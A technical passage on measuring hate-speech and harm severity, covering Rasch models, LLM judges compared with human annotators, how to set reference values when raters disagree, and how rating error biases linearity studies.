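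Annotators did not use the five answers consistently on several questions, so the team merged some answers, leaving two each for violence, genocide, dehumanization and status. The team also removed annotators who worked too fast, failed to notice obvious target groups or gave erratic ratings. Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* lists 39,565 comments and 7,912 annotators in the public release, so about three in ten annotators are missing from it. As a rough guide, the card labels scores above 0.5 as hate speech, scores below −1 as counterspeech or support, and scores in between as neutral or ambiguous.

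*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) reports a reliability of 0.94 for its comment scores, so measurement error accounts for about 6% of their variance. In the current version, the team considers this enough to distinguish five or six strata, fewer than the eight levels it had defined.

Counting yes votes on the hate speech question would have been a poor substitute for the full scale, because annotators' agreement on that question correlated only 0.60 with the full score and so explained 36% of the variance. The count cannot distinguish an insult from a call for genocide if all four annotators call both hate speech. Perspective's toxicity score correlated 0.66 with the scale, and its identity attack score correlated 0.42. These correlations support Hartmann and colleagues' warning against reading Perspective scores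 as severity, although Jigsaw trained Perspective on a different definition of harm.

### What the model assumes and how misfit shows

The Rasch model assumes that severity is a single dimension, so one number can describe how severe a comment is. It also assumes that a rater's threshold shifts all of that rater's answers equally. If Ben needs one logit more severity than Ana to call a comment insulting, he also needs one logit more to call it violent, whichever group the comment is about. Finally, the model assumes that answers to every question change equally sharply with severity, so the equation has no separate slope for each question. Rasch analysts keep these restrictions even when a looser model would fit better, because under them a comment's estimated severity does not depend on which questions or raters measured it. They treat poor fit as a reason to revise the questions or examine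 the raters.

Fit statistics compare each answer with the model's prediction. The analyst divides the gap by the standard deviation that the model predicts and squares the result. The mean of these squares over many answers should be about 1. If Ana answered "disagree" in the example above, her score of 0 would be 2.8 standard deviations below her predicted average of 1.58, giving a square of 7.9. One such answer is not a concern, but an annotator who produces them regularly is either careless or working from a different idea of harm. A mean far below 1 is also suspicious because it suggests that the annotator gives the same answer to nearly everything. Sachdeva and colleagues report that the team kept annotators whose infit was between 0.37 and 1.9. Infit is a version of the statistic that gives more weight to answers that are hard to predict.

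All ten questions fitted well by the same measure, with infit values from 0.85 to 1.10. But these values describe the data after cleaning, so they don't show that the original ratings fitted. Removing poorly fitting annotators can also remove people who hold a consistent but different view of harm. The model has no term for their disagreement, which isn't a shift in threshold.

The corpus itself contains evidence against a single dimension. Kennedy and colleagues report the questions' polychoric correlations, which are meant to correct for some answers being rarer than others. If the questions measured one dimension equally sharply, these correlations would all be about the same size. They range from 0.31 to 0.93, with the highest between violence and genocide. Sachdeva and colleagues, who use ordinary rank correlations, interpret the weaker correlations between distant questions as a sign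 that the questions cover the whole range. That is reasonable for rank correlations, which fall when one answer is much rarer than another, but it doesn't explain the spread in the polychoric correlations.

*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) reports that people of different ages and personalities had different patterns of answers when they rated hate speech on several dimensions. Its test, strict invariance, is demanding and can fail merely because one group's answers are noisier.

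The objection is stronger for harm in general than for hate speech. Harm in general includes both politely worded recipes for nerve gas and vicious insults that give nobody a weapon. To put both on a single scale, evaluators would have to decide how to weigh physical danger against degradation, and a rating model can't determine that. It is safer to build one scale per category of harm and test linearity within each.

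A rater's threshold can also vary with the group a post is about. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, 2021) had 857 US adults label 56 posts about eight social groups, and fitted a separate Rasch model for each group. People labeled posts as hate speech more readily when they considered the target group competent. The effect was small, about 3% more hate labels for each point on an eight-point competence scale, and the researchers had chosen posts on which expert annotators disagreed. In the Berkeley corpus, annotators were more likely to see hate speech in comments about groups they belonged to.

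### Nine language models on the human scale

Language models can differ in threshold far more than trained people do. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), the thresholds of twelve model judges grading essays spanned 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. On another set of essays, their thresholds spanned 15 to 33% of the score range, while those of two trained human graders differed by about 1%.

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) made a similar comparison for hate speech. They put the corpus's ten questions to nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. The models rated 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 human annotations, and a larger set of 5,990 comments. Each comment in the larger set had at least four annotators, at least three quarters of whom had agreed on which group it targeted.

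Sachdeva and Boudol first built a scale from the models' ratings alone, using the 5,990 comments. This scale ranked the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.916. Scales fitted separately have different zeros, a problem that also arises in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which fits one Rasch model to people's ratings of summaries and another to language models' ratings. Sachdeva and Boudol therefore aligned the two scales at the sentiment question and compared the distances between questions. Respect, attack and insult had similar spacing on both scales, but dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale. Less noise in the models' answers does not explain this pattern well, because more consistent raters produce larger distances in logits across the whole scale, and here only the severe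 end is wider.

They then fixed the comment severities and question difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings and used the 70 reference comments to estimate the models' thresholds. All nine thresholds were below the median human's, so the models gave higher ratings more readily than a typical annotator. The thresholds ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. That gap of 1.09 logits means Llama's odds of choosing the higher of two neighboring answers were about three times GPT-5.4's. Across a wider set of 33 models, more capable models tended to have higher thresholds (a correlation of 0.52), which would bring them closer to the median human.

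One threshold per model did not describe the ratings fully. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term μᵢⱼ for each combination of question and model:

log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ − μᵢⱼ

A positive μᵢⱼ means that model j needs more evidence to answer yes to question i than its overall threshold would predict. Thirty of the 90 terms were significant at p < 0.1, where chance alone would produce about nine, and a joint test of all 90 gave a p-value far below 0.001. All nine models answered yes to the general hate speech question more readily than expected, but most did so less readily than expected on dehumanization, violence and genocide.

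On those three severe questions, which covered dehumanization, violence and genocide, the models' step difficulties also had no consistent order, so the five answers did not work as five levels. In the example of Ana and Ben, reaching "agree" was harder than reaching "neutral". If those two difficulties were swapped, "neutral" would never be the most likely answer for any comment, and raters would tend to jump from "disagree" to "agree". The models still agreed closely with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 on the violence question, so an evaluator who checked only agreement would have missed the problem. The human annotators had similar trouble with these questions, which is why the Berkeley team had reduced each question to two answers.

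The thresholds also depended on the prompt, so a published threshold describes a model together with its prompt. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, putting the genocide question first, most models' thresholds rose. The rise was significant only for the four least capable of the nine models: Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5. The effect was largest for GPT-OSS, whose odds of choosing the higher answer were 1.84 times as high in the original order as in the reversed one. Asking the questions one at a time made little difference to most models but lowered MiniMax's threshold from −0.40 to −1.03.

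Thresholds also varied with the target group, shifting significantly in 82 of 126 combinations of model and group. All nine models gave higher ratings than expected to comments about Muslims, and generally lower ratings than expected to comments about gay people. For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally had higher thresholds than expected and the less capable ones had lower thresholds. These differences violate the assumption that a threshold shifts all ratings equally, and they can resemble a severity effect if the severe comments in a test set mostly concern one group.

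Sachdeva and Boudol limit their conclusions to hate speech in a largely English corpus. They collected one answer per comment from each model and acknowledge that other prompts could change the estimates.

### How far this is a linearity result

None of these results measures linearity, because none shows how a model's bias changes with comment severity. The rank correlation ignores spacing, so it would stay perfect even if a model compressed the scores of all comments above 1.5 into a narrow band. The overall threshold is one number per model, so it captures only the constant part of the bias. The 90 interactions vary by question rather than by severity, because every comment gets the same ten questions.

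The interactions give a reason to suspect non-linearity. Almost any rater will find a call for murder disrespectful, so differences among the most severe comments depend mainly on the answers about violence and genocide. Relative to human raters, a model whose threshold on those questions is higher than its overall threshold should score severe comments lower than it scores mild ones. But the size of the effect is unclear, and the model's bias might not change sign. If a model has an overall threshold of −0.5 and an interaction of +0.3 on the violence question, its threshold on that question is −0.2, so it would still rate a comment as violent more readily than a human rater at 0.

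The fitted step difficulties could also hide some non-linearity. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the human severities and question difficulties but estimated new step difficulties from the models' answers. If all nine models avoided the extreme answers, the estimated step difficulties would spread out to match, and no model's threshold would show the compression.

A true linearity study would compute a model's bias within bands of the comment score, for example below −1, from −1 to 0.5, from 0.5 to 1.5, and above 1.5. The evaluators would convert the model's ten answers about each comment into a score, keeping the question and step difficulties at their human values, as Kennedy and colleagues already do with the output of their own prediction models. The evaluators would then subtract the human score and average the differences in each band. Hypothetical biases of +0.5, +0.5, +0.4 and −0.3 logits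 would show that the model overrates most comments and underrates the worst.

The 5,990 comments and the models' ratings of them would be enough to attempt this. But most of the comments have human scores from only a few annotators each, and errors in those scores would distort the measured biases at both ends of the range. The 70 reference comments have much more precise scores, but each written level has only about ten of them.

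### Why the gap does not show which side is wrong

Even a clear change in bias from band to band would show only that the models and the annotators differ. One comment in the reference set speaks of violent actions against disabled people. About 88% of the annotators and a similar share of the models called it violent, but 75% of the annotators also called it genocidal, compared with 11% of the models (one in nine). The genocide question asks whether the comment "calls for the deliberate killing of a large group of people". Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read such questions more literally. If the comment describes beatings, most of the models correctly answered the question as written, and the annotators who called it genocidal were expressing how appalling they found it.

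The models' answers seem less reliable on the general hate speech question. Sachdeva and Boudol found that the models tended to answer yes whenever negative language appeared near the name of a social group, and they suspect that safety training causes this. The human answers seem the better guide here, although the evidence comes from a reading of selected comments where the models and humans differed most.

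This is a question of construct validity, meaning whether an instrument measures what it is supposed to measure. The Berkeley team had some evidence of it for human annotators, because the questions came out in the expected order of difficulty and average scores rose with the written levels. Sachdeva and Boudol argue that this evidence may not apply to language models answering the same questions. On the models' own scale, the dehumanization question ranked higher in difficulty than it did for humans, and the hate speech question ranked lower.

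Whether the human scale is the right reference depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Its median rater is the median of a group of US crowd workers in 2019, more than 80% of them white. An evaluator who wants to predict how such people would react should treat their answers as correct and count the models' literal readings as errors. For a platform enforcing a written rule against calls for genocide, the literal reading may be the right one, and some of the human scores would need correcting before being used as reference values.

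## Setting reference values when people disagree

A linearity study needs one reference value for each item, but human raters often disagree. Suppose a news site reports an eviction and a reader comments, "Someone should pay that landlord a visit tonight." On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 4 (extreme), five people rate the comment 0, 0, 1, 3 and 4. If a classifier gives it a 2, that score is two levels too high with a reference value of 0 and two levels too low with a reference value of 4. The evaluators need to know why the ratings differ before they choose a reference value.

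### Five sources of disagreement

One of the people who gave a 0 may have clicked through without reading. Careless ratings like this are mistakes that the rater would correct on a second look.

Raters can also differ in their thresholds. Two people may both read the comment as a veiled threat, yet one rates it 1 and the other 3, because the second rates everything higher.

The comment itself is ambiguous, since "a visit" could mean a beating, a protest on the doorstep or a stern conversation. The five raters saw nothing else the reader wrote. Context can change a rating even when the wording is clear. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* cites an experiment on hate speech in which people found a public remark more offensive if the target answered back, and a private remark more offensive if the target did not.

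The policy may also be unclear. Suppose all five raters think the comment hints at violence, but their instructions prohibit "threats" without mentioning hints. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* calls this problem vagueness, where a broad concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined. It reserves "ambiguity" for cases where the rater lacks the context to infer what the speaker meant.

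Finally, the raters may hold different values. One believes people who lose their homes should be free to vent at those who evicted them, while another believes any hint of violence at a person's home is serious. They agree on what the comment means and what the policy says, and neither would change their rating after rereading the comment.

| Source | Do more raters remove it? | Does a clearer policy remove it? |
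|---|---|---|
| Careless rating | Largely, if the mistakes are random | No |
| Different thresholds | No, but the panel's average becomes more stable | Partly, if it gives examples for each level |
| Ambiguous item | No | Only if it has a rule for unclear cases |
| Ambiguous policy | No | Yes |
| Different values | No | From the ratings, but not from the raters' views |

Adding raters therefore solves only one of the five problems. When a comment is ambiguous or raters' values conflict, a panel of five thousand would only give a more precise estimate of how people split. Ambiguous items need more context, such as the rest of the thread. The Rasch model can estimate differences in raters' thresholds and subtract them.

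A clearer policy can lead people with different values to assign the same number, because they are now applying a rule instead of giving an opinion. They still disagree, but the person who wrote the rule has settled the question for them.

Evaluators can find the source of a disagreement with a few follow-up checks. If the same raters see the comment again a month later, careless ratings will tend to change, while ratings based on values will mostly stay the same. A difference in thresholds will appear on nearly every item. To identify other sources, raters can write down what they think the speaker meant and which rule they applied. If two raters give the same meaning and the same rule but different numbers, and their thresholds don't explain the gap, they probably differ in values.

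### What the reference value stands for

One way to set reference values for disputed labels is by consensus, which ASTM allows as a basis for an accepted reference value. A panel could discuss the landlord comment, agree on a reference value of 2 and record its reasons. One objection is that a panel can agree on anything, so a classifier that matches its values has only been shown to match that panel. Defenders can reply that physical measurement has relied on conventions too. Until 2019 the kilogram was defined as the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris, so it made no sense to ask whether the cylinder was correct. The definition mattered because it let laboratories everywhere compare their results.

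A convention can set reference values only if other people can reproduce it. When a metal cylinder defined the kilogram, laboratories could compare a new weight with copies of the cylinder and get nearly the same answer. But people can't work out how to rate a new comment from a panel's ruling on another one. Evaluators who rely on a convention should therefore have a second panel rate the same items independently. If the two panels often differ by a whole level, the reference values reflect the first panel's judgment rather than a convention that others can apply.

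Alternatively, the reference value can be the correct reading of one written policy. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call this prescriptive labeling. Annotators put their own opinions aside and apply the policy. Under descriptive labeling, annotators give their own opinions, and the differences among them are part of the result. In a prescriptive project, the same five ratings mean that at least three raters made a mistake or the policy has a gap, but in a descriptive project all five may be right. If the instructions do not tell annotators which task they have, some will apply the policy and others will give their opinions, and nobody can tell the two kinds of label apart afterwards.

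A written rule seldom settles every case, which is the main difficulty for the prescriptive approach. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* describes a study that showed annotators Twitter's definition of hateful conduct. Their opinions moved only part of the way toward the definition, and Krippendorff's alpha was just 0.29. The paper also cites another study, in which two expert moderators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46, where 1 is again perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But a definition of a few lines is a very limited policy, and when people trying to apply a rule disagree, its writers can see which parts to rewrite. If they add that a hint of violence counts as a threat, the landlord comment might become a clear 3.

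A clear policy can still be a bad measure of harm. If the rule exempted hints, the comment would have a reference value of 0, and a classifier that didn't flag it would count as accurate. That result suits a site that wants to enforce its own rule, but not a researcher who wants to know how much intimidation people face there.

The remaining option is to keep the disagreement and use the distribution of judgments in a named population as the reference. Barbara Plank defended this option in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), as did Cabitza, Campagner and Basile in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2023). The reference for the landlord comment would then be a score of 0 from 40% of raters and scores of 1, 3 and 4 from 20% each. The evaluators have to say who those raters represent, because the site's readers, tenants in general and people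 who have received threats could all give different distributions.

Critics can reply that counting opinions does not establish how harmful something is. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* cites research finding that people with more anti-Black prejudice tended to invoke free speech when the target of hate speech was Black, and were less inclined to see a hate crime. In a population with many such people, posts attacking Black people would get low reference values because of the prejudice the classifier is supposed to detect. A distribution of ratings at least preserves the dissent that a majority label discards. But the site still has to remove or keep each comment, so somebody must set a policy on what share of objections is enough for removal.

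As with the hate speech ratings, the choice depends on the purpose. The policy suits enforcing a rule, and the distribution of ratings suits predicting how people will react. A convention makes most sense for an anchor set, a fixed set of items that evaluators score again whenever the classifier or policy changes, because those reference values mainly need to stay the same.

### Reducing five ratings to one reference value

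After choosing a population, evaluators still have to turn its ratings into something they can compare with the classifier's score. Suppose three of the five raters are tenants, who gave the comment 0, 0 and 1, and the other two are landlords, who gave it 3 and 4. The classifier scores the comment 2.

| Rule | Reference value | Classifier's bias |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (most common rating) | 0 | +2.0 |
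| Median | 1 | +1.0 |
| Mean | 1.6 | +0.4 |
| Tenants' mean | 0.33 | +1.67 |
| Landlords' mean | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| Full distribution | 40% at 0, 20% each at 1, 3 and 4 | No single difference |

No rating has a majority here, so the "majority vote" is only the most common rating. The result can also depend on a single rater. If one of the raters who chose 0 had chosen 1 instead, the most common rating would change from 0 to 1, while the mean would rise only from 1.6 to 1.8. Majority vote does suit a prescriptive project in which most raters apply the policy correctly and a few make mistakes, because the mistakes don't affect the result.

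The mean uses every rating, but it assumes equal steps between levels, and here it fits nobody's opinion well. A classifier that scores the comment 2 looks nearly perfect against the mean, although none of the five raters chose 2. If half the population thinks the comment is idle grumbling and the other half thinks it incites an assault, the mean makes it look moderately harmful, which neither half believes.

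Separate references for each group avoid this problem when the members of each group agree with one another. Otherwise, each reference still averages over disagreement within its group. Separate references also require more raters, because a mean based on two landlords is not reliable.

Comparing whole distributions loses the least information, but it changes what counts as a good classifier. One common measure, the earth mover's distance, is the average number of levels that ratings must move to turn one distribution into the other. A judge that always scores the comment 1 is 1.4 levels from the raters' distribution, and one that always scores it 2 is 1.6 levels away. A judge that returns 0 half the time and 4 half the time is only 0.6 levels away, so it ranks best of the three. This is reasonable if the judge is supposed to simulate a randomly chosen reader. It is a poor way to choose a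 moderator, because the comment would get a 0 or a 4 at random.

Evaluators can combine the approaches by plotting bias against the mean rating or the policy reading and reporting the spread of ratings alongside it. Readers can then see which points use a value that raters agreed on and which use an average of opposing ratings.

### Forced choices and response sets

All of these rules start with a single rating from each person. A rater who hesitates between 1 and 3 has to pick one, and the data don't record the hesitation. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this format forced choice and compares it with response sets, in which raters mark every answer they consider reasonable.

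An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), describes how a response set becomes a forced choice. A rater begins with the set of answers that he or she would consistently endorse after careful thought. A lapse of attention may add an answer to the set or drop one. The rater then picks a single answer from what is left. For one item, the model is

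O = F · E · θ

θ lists the share of raters who hold each possible set. E contains the probability that a rater who holds one set reports another, and F the probability that a rater with a given set picks each answer. O lists the shares of forced choices, which is all that most datasets contain.

In the following invented example, people and two LLM judges label the landlord comment as harmful or not harmful, and none of the labels are careless mistakes. Each judge labels the comment many times, so its labels form a distribution, as the people's do.

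| | Accept only "harmful" | Accept only "harmless" | Accept both | Choose "harmful" when forced | Accept "harmful" at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 30% | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Judge A | 20% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Judge B | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |

Judge A gives the same response sets as the people, but its forced choices differ when both answers seem reasonable. In those cases, the people choose "harmless" four times out of five, while judge A chooses "harmful" four times out of five. Judge B never rates both answers as reasonable, but its forced choices match the people's exactly. An evaluator who had only the forced choices would therefore prefer judge B.

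Suppose the site hides a comment when at least half of its readers would accept calling it harmful. It should hide this one, because 70% of people accept "harmful" in their response sets. Judge A would hide it, but judge B would not. Collecting more forced choices would not reveal the mistake, because infinitely many combinations of response sets produce the same 30% and 70% split in those choices.

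In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual validation methods can select a judge that performs up to 31% worse than the one their response-set method selects. They measured how well each judge decides which outputs to filter and how well it estimates the share of outputs with some property, such as being toxic. On a task rating the fluency of summaries, one common agreement measure picked a judge whose error in estimating the share of fluent outputs was 28 percentage points larger than the best judge's.

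The 31% figure is a worst case that depends on an assumption. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets. They varied β, the probability that a person who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. In the example above, β for the people is 40/70, or 0.57. They took the range for β from the language models, whose values on the fluency task ran from 0.1 to 0.53. Nobody knows whether people's values lie in the same range.

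A toxicity test in the earlier version shows how much the results depend on β. It used 200 reader comments from the public Civil Comments dataset. Between 10% and 50% of annotators had called each comment toxic. Each agreement measure was used to select one of five models as the best judge. The percentages below show how often that judge and the simulated people made the same filtering decision.

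| Agreement measure | Judge picked at β = 0 | Same decision | Judge picked at β = 0.3 | Same decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% |
| Cohen's kappa | Mistral Large | 27% | Mistral Large | 75% |
| KL divergence, people to judge | Mistral Small | 6% | Mistral Small | 84% |
| Squared error on response sets | Mistral Small | 6% | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79% |
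| Best available judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61% | Mistral Small | 84% |

Hit rate is the share of comments on which the judge and the people have the same most common answer. Cohen's kappa adjusts this kind of agreement for chance. KL divergence compares the two distributions of forced choices, and in this direction it heavily penalizes a judge that rules out an answer people gave. The last measure compares how often people and the judge accept each answer.

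Mistral Small's win at β = 0.3 is weak evidence that it recognizes toxicity well. At β = 0, its estimate of the share of toxic comments was 94 percentage points too high, so it must have labeled nearly every comment toxic. Its answers did not improve as β increased. The simulated people accepted "toxic" as a label for more of the comments until they agreed with it. A test set with no undisputed comments can't show whether such a judge recognizes toxicity well or flags everything.

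The response-set measure also picked this judge at β = 0, where it was by far the worst choice. Averaged over the 11 tasks in the later experiments, the same kind of measure beat the forced-choice measures at every value of β. The toxicity result may therefore be an exception or a product of the earlier setup. Either way, evaluators should measure β before relying on any of these rankings. The models are long out of date, but the problem is not specific to them.

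Measuring β need not take many ratings. Guerdan and colleagues found that about 100 items rated in both formats were enough to estimate F, and that the resulting measure did almost as well as one with complete information. When only forced-choice ratings are available, they recommend KL divergence in the direction shown above. They prefer to avoid the problem by adding a "maybe" option to the question and telling raters exactly when to use it.

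Some classifiers already have an extra label for disputed cases. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) describe Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as a way to handle cases that depend on the policy. But when they compare Qwen3Guard and other classifiers with their own, they follow earlier comparisons and convert any such label to one of the two used in the benchmarks. The extra label does not help an evaluation if the reference labels don't include it.

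The method can be adapted to a severity scale from 0 to 4 by asking raters for the lowest and highest levels they would defend. This allows 15 possible answers, while letting raters mark any combination of levels would allow an unwieldy 31. The person who gave the landlord comment a 1 might report "0 to 3". The evaluators then have a low and a high reference value for every item and can fit the slope once to the low values and once to the high values.

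Forced choices can also distort a linearity study directly. Most people would defend only one level for a birthday greeting or a detailed bomb plot, so how they resolve doubts matters mainly in the middle of the range. A judge that interprets every comment as people do, but rounds up when they round down, will have little bias at the two ends and a positive bias in between. The fitted slope can still be close to zero.

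### Whether disputes cluster in the middle of the range

*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for models that accept text, images, video and sound, provides evidence that people and classifiers disagree in the middle of the severity range. Five LLM judges voted on whether each answer was harmful. Three trained annotators then labeled a sample of 500 answers, and the judges' majority matched the annotators' majority on harm 89.6% of the time.

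Pan and colleagues examined 39 disagreements about harm and attributed 24 (61.5%) to borderline severity, 10 (25.6%) to cultural context and 5 (12.8%) to genuine errors by the judges. The total is puzzling because an accuracy of 89.6% on 500 answers implies 52 disagreements. Thirty-nine would fit an accuracy of 92.2%, the average for three questions, including whether the model understood the request and whether it refused.

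Taken at face value, the breakdown suggests that only about one disagreement in eight was a classifier error. But it doesn't establish that disputes cluster in the middle of the severity range. If 60% of all 500 answers were borderline, chance would make about the same share of the disagreements borderline, close to the 61.5% observed, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 500 were borderline. If the people who sorted the cases already knew that each one was disputed, they may also have called some borderline for that reason, which would make the result partly circular.

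Pan and colleagues also argue that most of the disagreements come from ambiguity in the task, since even the human annotators did not agree perfectly (their kappa was 0.84). But voting removes some individual variation, so if ambiguity were the only cause, the human and judge majorities should agree better than individual annotators do. Their kappa on harm was lower, at 0.78. This may reflect a systematic difference between people and judges, though a comparison of two kappas is not strong evidence.

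A plot of disagreement against the mean rating also tends to rise in the middle, whatever the raters think, because the scale has a minimum and a maximum. On a scale from 0 to 4, an item with a mean rating of 2 can have a standard deviation of up to 2, if half the raters choose 0 and half choose 4. An item with a mean of 0.2 cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.87, because nearly all the raters must have chosen 0.

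A fair test would use one set of raters to place the items on the severity scale and another set to measure disagreement. It would then compare the disagreement at each severity with what the Rasch model predicts. Disagreement about moderately harmful items would show that people have special trouble with them only if it exceeded the prediction.

Many evaluators drop disputed items on the grounds that an item without an agreed label cannot test a classifier. If disputes cluster in the middle of the severity range, the remaining items will be mostly harmless or extreme. The fitted line then depends mainly on items at the two ends, and the study provides almost no evidence about the middle, where the classifier's decisions are hardest. Keeping the disputed items and reporting their results separately avoids this problem.

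### One study for each defensible reference

When several references are defensible, evaluators can run the analysis once with each. The classifier's scores stay the same, so the extra work is obtaining the reference values. In a constructed example, a classifier has scored equal numbers of five kinds of comment about landlords. The policy treats veiled threats like open ones, and tenants and landlords have given their opinions.

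| Kind of comment | Classifier's mean score | Policy | Tenants' mean | Landlords' mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite complaints | 0.2 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Insults | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Veiled threats | 1.8 | 3 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Open threats | 2.8 | 3 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Calls for arson | 3.6 | 4 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| **Mean bias** | | −0.36 | +0.68 | −0.60 |
| **Slope of the bias** | | −0.19 | +0.09 | −0.06 |

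The three slopes range from −0.19 to +0.09. With a tolerance of ±0.1, and ignoring sampling error, the classifier is linear enough for tenants and for landlords but not for the policy. The evaluators should report all three slopes, because their average, −0.05, would suggest a nearly linear classifier but does not correspond to any actual policy or population.

The slopes also don't show the most important result, which is that the classifier rates veiled threats 1.2 levels too low according to the policy and the landlords, but 1.2 levels too high according to the tenants. No adjustment to the classifier could satisfy everyone. On open threats, its ratings are 0.2 levels below the policy's and fall between those of the two groups. A table of biases by level and reference shows which errors the developer can fix and which depend on whose judgment counts.

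More items or raters will narrow the confidence interval around each slope, but the gap between −0.19 and +0.09 will remain. Evaluators can claim that a classifier is linear whichever reference one prefers only if it passes an equivalence test for every reference on their list. They should fix the list, like the tolerance, before scoring anything. A reference belongs on it if somebody would use it to make a decision, as a site would use its policy.

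A difference between two groups' slopes means that the groups space the comments differently on the severity scale, not that the classifier treats the groups differently, because both slopes use the same classifier scores. The groups should have similar numbers of raters per item, since random error in the reference values also changes the slope.

That requirement is hard to meet with existing data. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, a typical comment may have only one rating, or none, from a given group of annotators, and only the few reference comments have enough ratings to average by group. An evaluator who wants a slope for each group will usually have to recruit raters for that purpose and have enough people from every group rate the same items.

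## How errors in the reference values imitate errors in the classifier

Whichever reference the evaluators choose, they usually estimate it from a few ratings per item, and those ratings contain random errors. The errors make the results less precise and tilt the fitted line, so a classifier that makes no mistakes can appear to overrate mild items and underrate severe ones.

### Regression dilution

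Suppose true severity t has a variance of 1 across the test items. One rater scores each item, and the rating x equals t plus an error e, which is unrelated to severity and also has a variance of 1. The classifier is perfect, so its score y equals t. Its measured bias is

b = y − x = t − (t + e) = −e

which is the rater's error with the sign reversed. The least-squares slope of the bias is its covariance with the rating, divided by the variance of the rating:

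a = Cov(b, x) / Var(x) = −Var(e) / [Var(t) + Var(e)] = −1 / (1 + 1) = −0.5

Some of the items that the rater placed 2 units above the average really are that severe, but others are milder items that the rater overrated. If severity and error both follow a bell curve, the true severity of these items averages only 1 unit above the average. The classifier correctly gives them an average of 1, so its bias appears to be −1. Items rated 2 units below the average have an apparent bias of +1 for the same reason. The classifier therefore appears to pull scores toward the average, an effect statisticians call regression dilution.

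Averaging ratings from k raters divides the error variance by k, so the slope becomes −1/(k + 1). The reliability in the table is the share of the variance in the reference values that comes from true severity.

| Raters averaged | Reliability | Apparent slope for a perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| 5 | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| 20 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

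A perfect classifier would fail the ±0.1 tolerance from the earlier examples if each item had five raters. Adding items would not help, because it would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong slope.

For a classifier whose score rises by m for each unit of true severity, the apparent slope of the bias is

a = mλ − 1

where λ is the reliability. The first hypothetical judge on the 0 to 4 scale had a slope of −0.3. With error-free reference values, that means m = 0.7. With a reliability of 0.7, a perfect judge would produce the same slope.

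Random rating errors affect other results less. They average out in the mean bias. They also scale every classifier's slope by the same λ, so the classifier that responds most strongly to severity still has the steepest line. Random errors in the classifier's scores add vertical scatter but do not flatten the line.

A wider range of severity reduces the dilution. If the true variance were 4 instead of 1, a single rater would produce a slope of −0.2. But evaluators can't get this benefit by using the same ratings to pick extra items from both ends of the range, because an item with an extreme rating tends to have a large error in that direction.

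Commissioned texts avoid the problem. If evaluators ask writers for a level 3 threat and use 3 as the reference value, the true severity scatters around the reference value, rather than the reference value scattering around the true severity. The classifier's apparent errors are then unrelated to the reference value, and the slope stays at zero. This design fails if the writers miss in a consistent direction, for example by making every level 4 text too tame.

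The Measuring Hate Speech corpus does fairly well by this standard. Its comment scores have a reported reliability of 0.94, so a perfect classifier would show a slope of about −0.06. The true reliability is probably lower, because an annotator who misreads a comment may repeat the mistake on all ten questions.

### Errors at the ends of the scale

On a scale from 0 to 4, an item wrongly rated 0 must be more severe than its rating, and an item wrongly rated 4 must be less severe. Any bias measured for a perfect classifier is therefore positive at level 0 and negative at level 4.

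In the constructed example below, equal numbers of items truly belong at each level. The rater makes errors in the same way as the earlier judge that missed by one level 20% of the time. The last column shows a judge that makes the same kinds of error independently of the rater.

| Rating | Average true severity | Bias of a perfect classifier | Bias of a judge as accurate as the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
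| 0 | 0.11 | +0.11 | +0.29 |
| 1 | 0.91 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.09 | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| 4 | 3.89 | −0.11 | −0.29 |
| **Slope** | | **−0.02** | **−0.10** |

The judge in the last column seems to compress the scale compared with the rater. If the evaluators used the judge's scores as the reference instead, the rater would seem to compress the scale by exactly as much.

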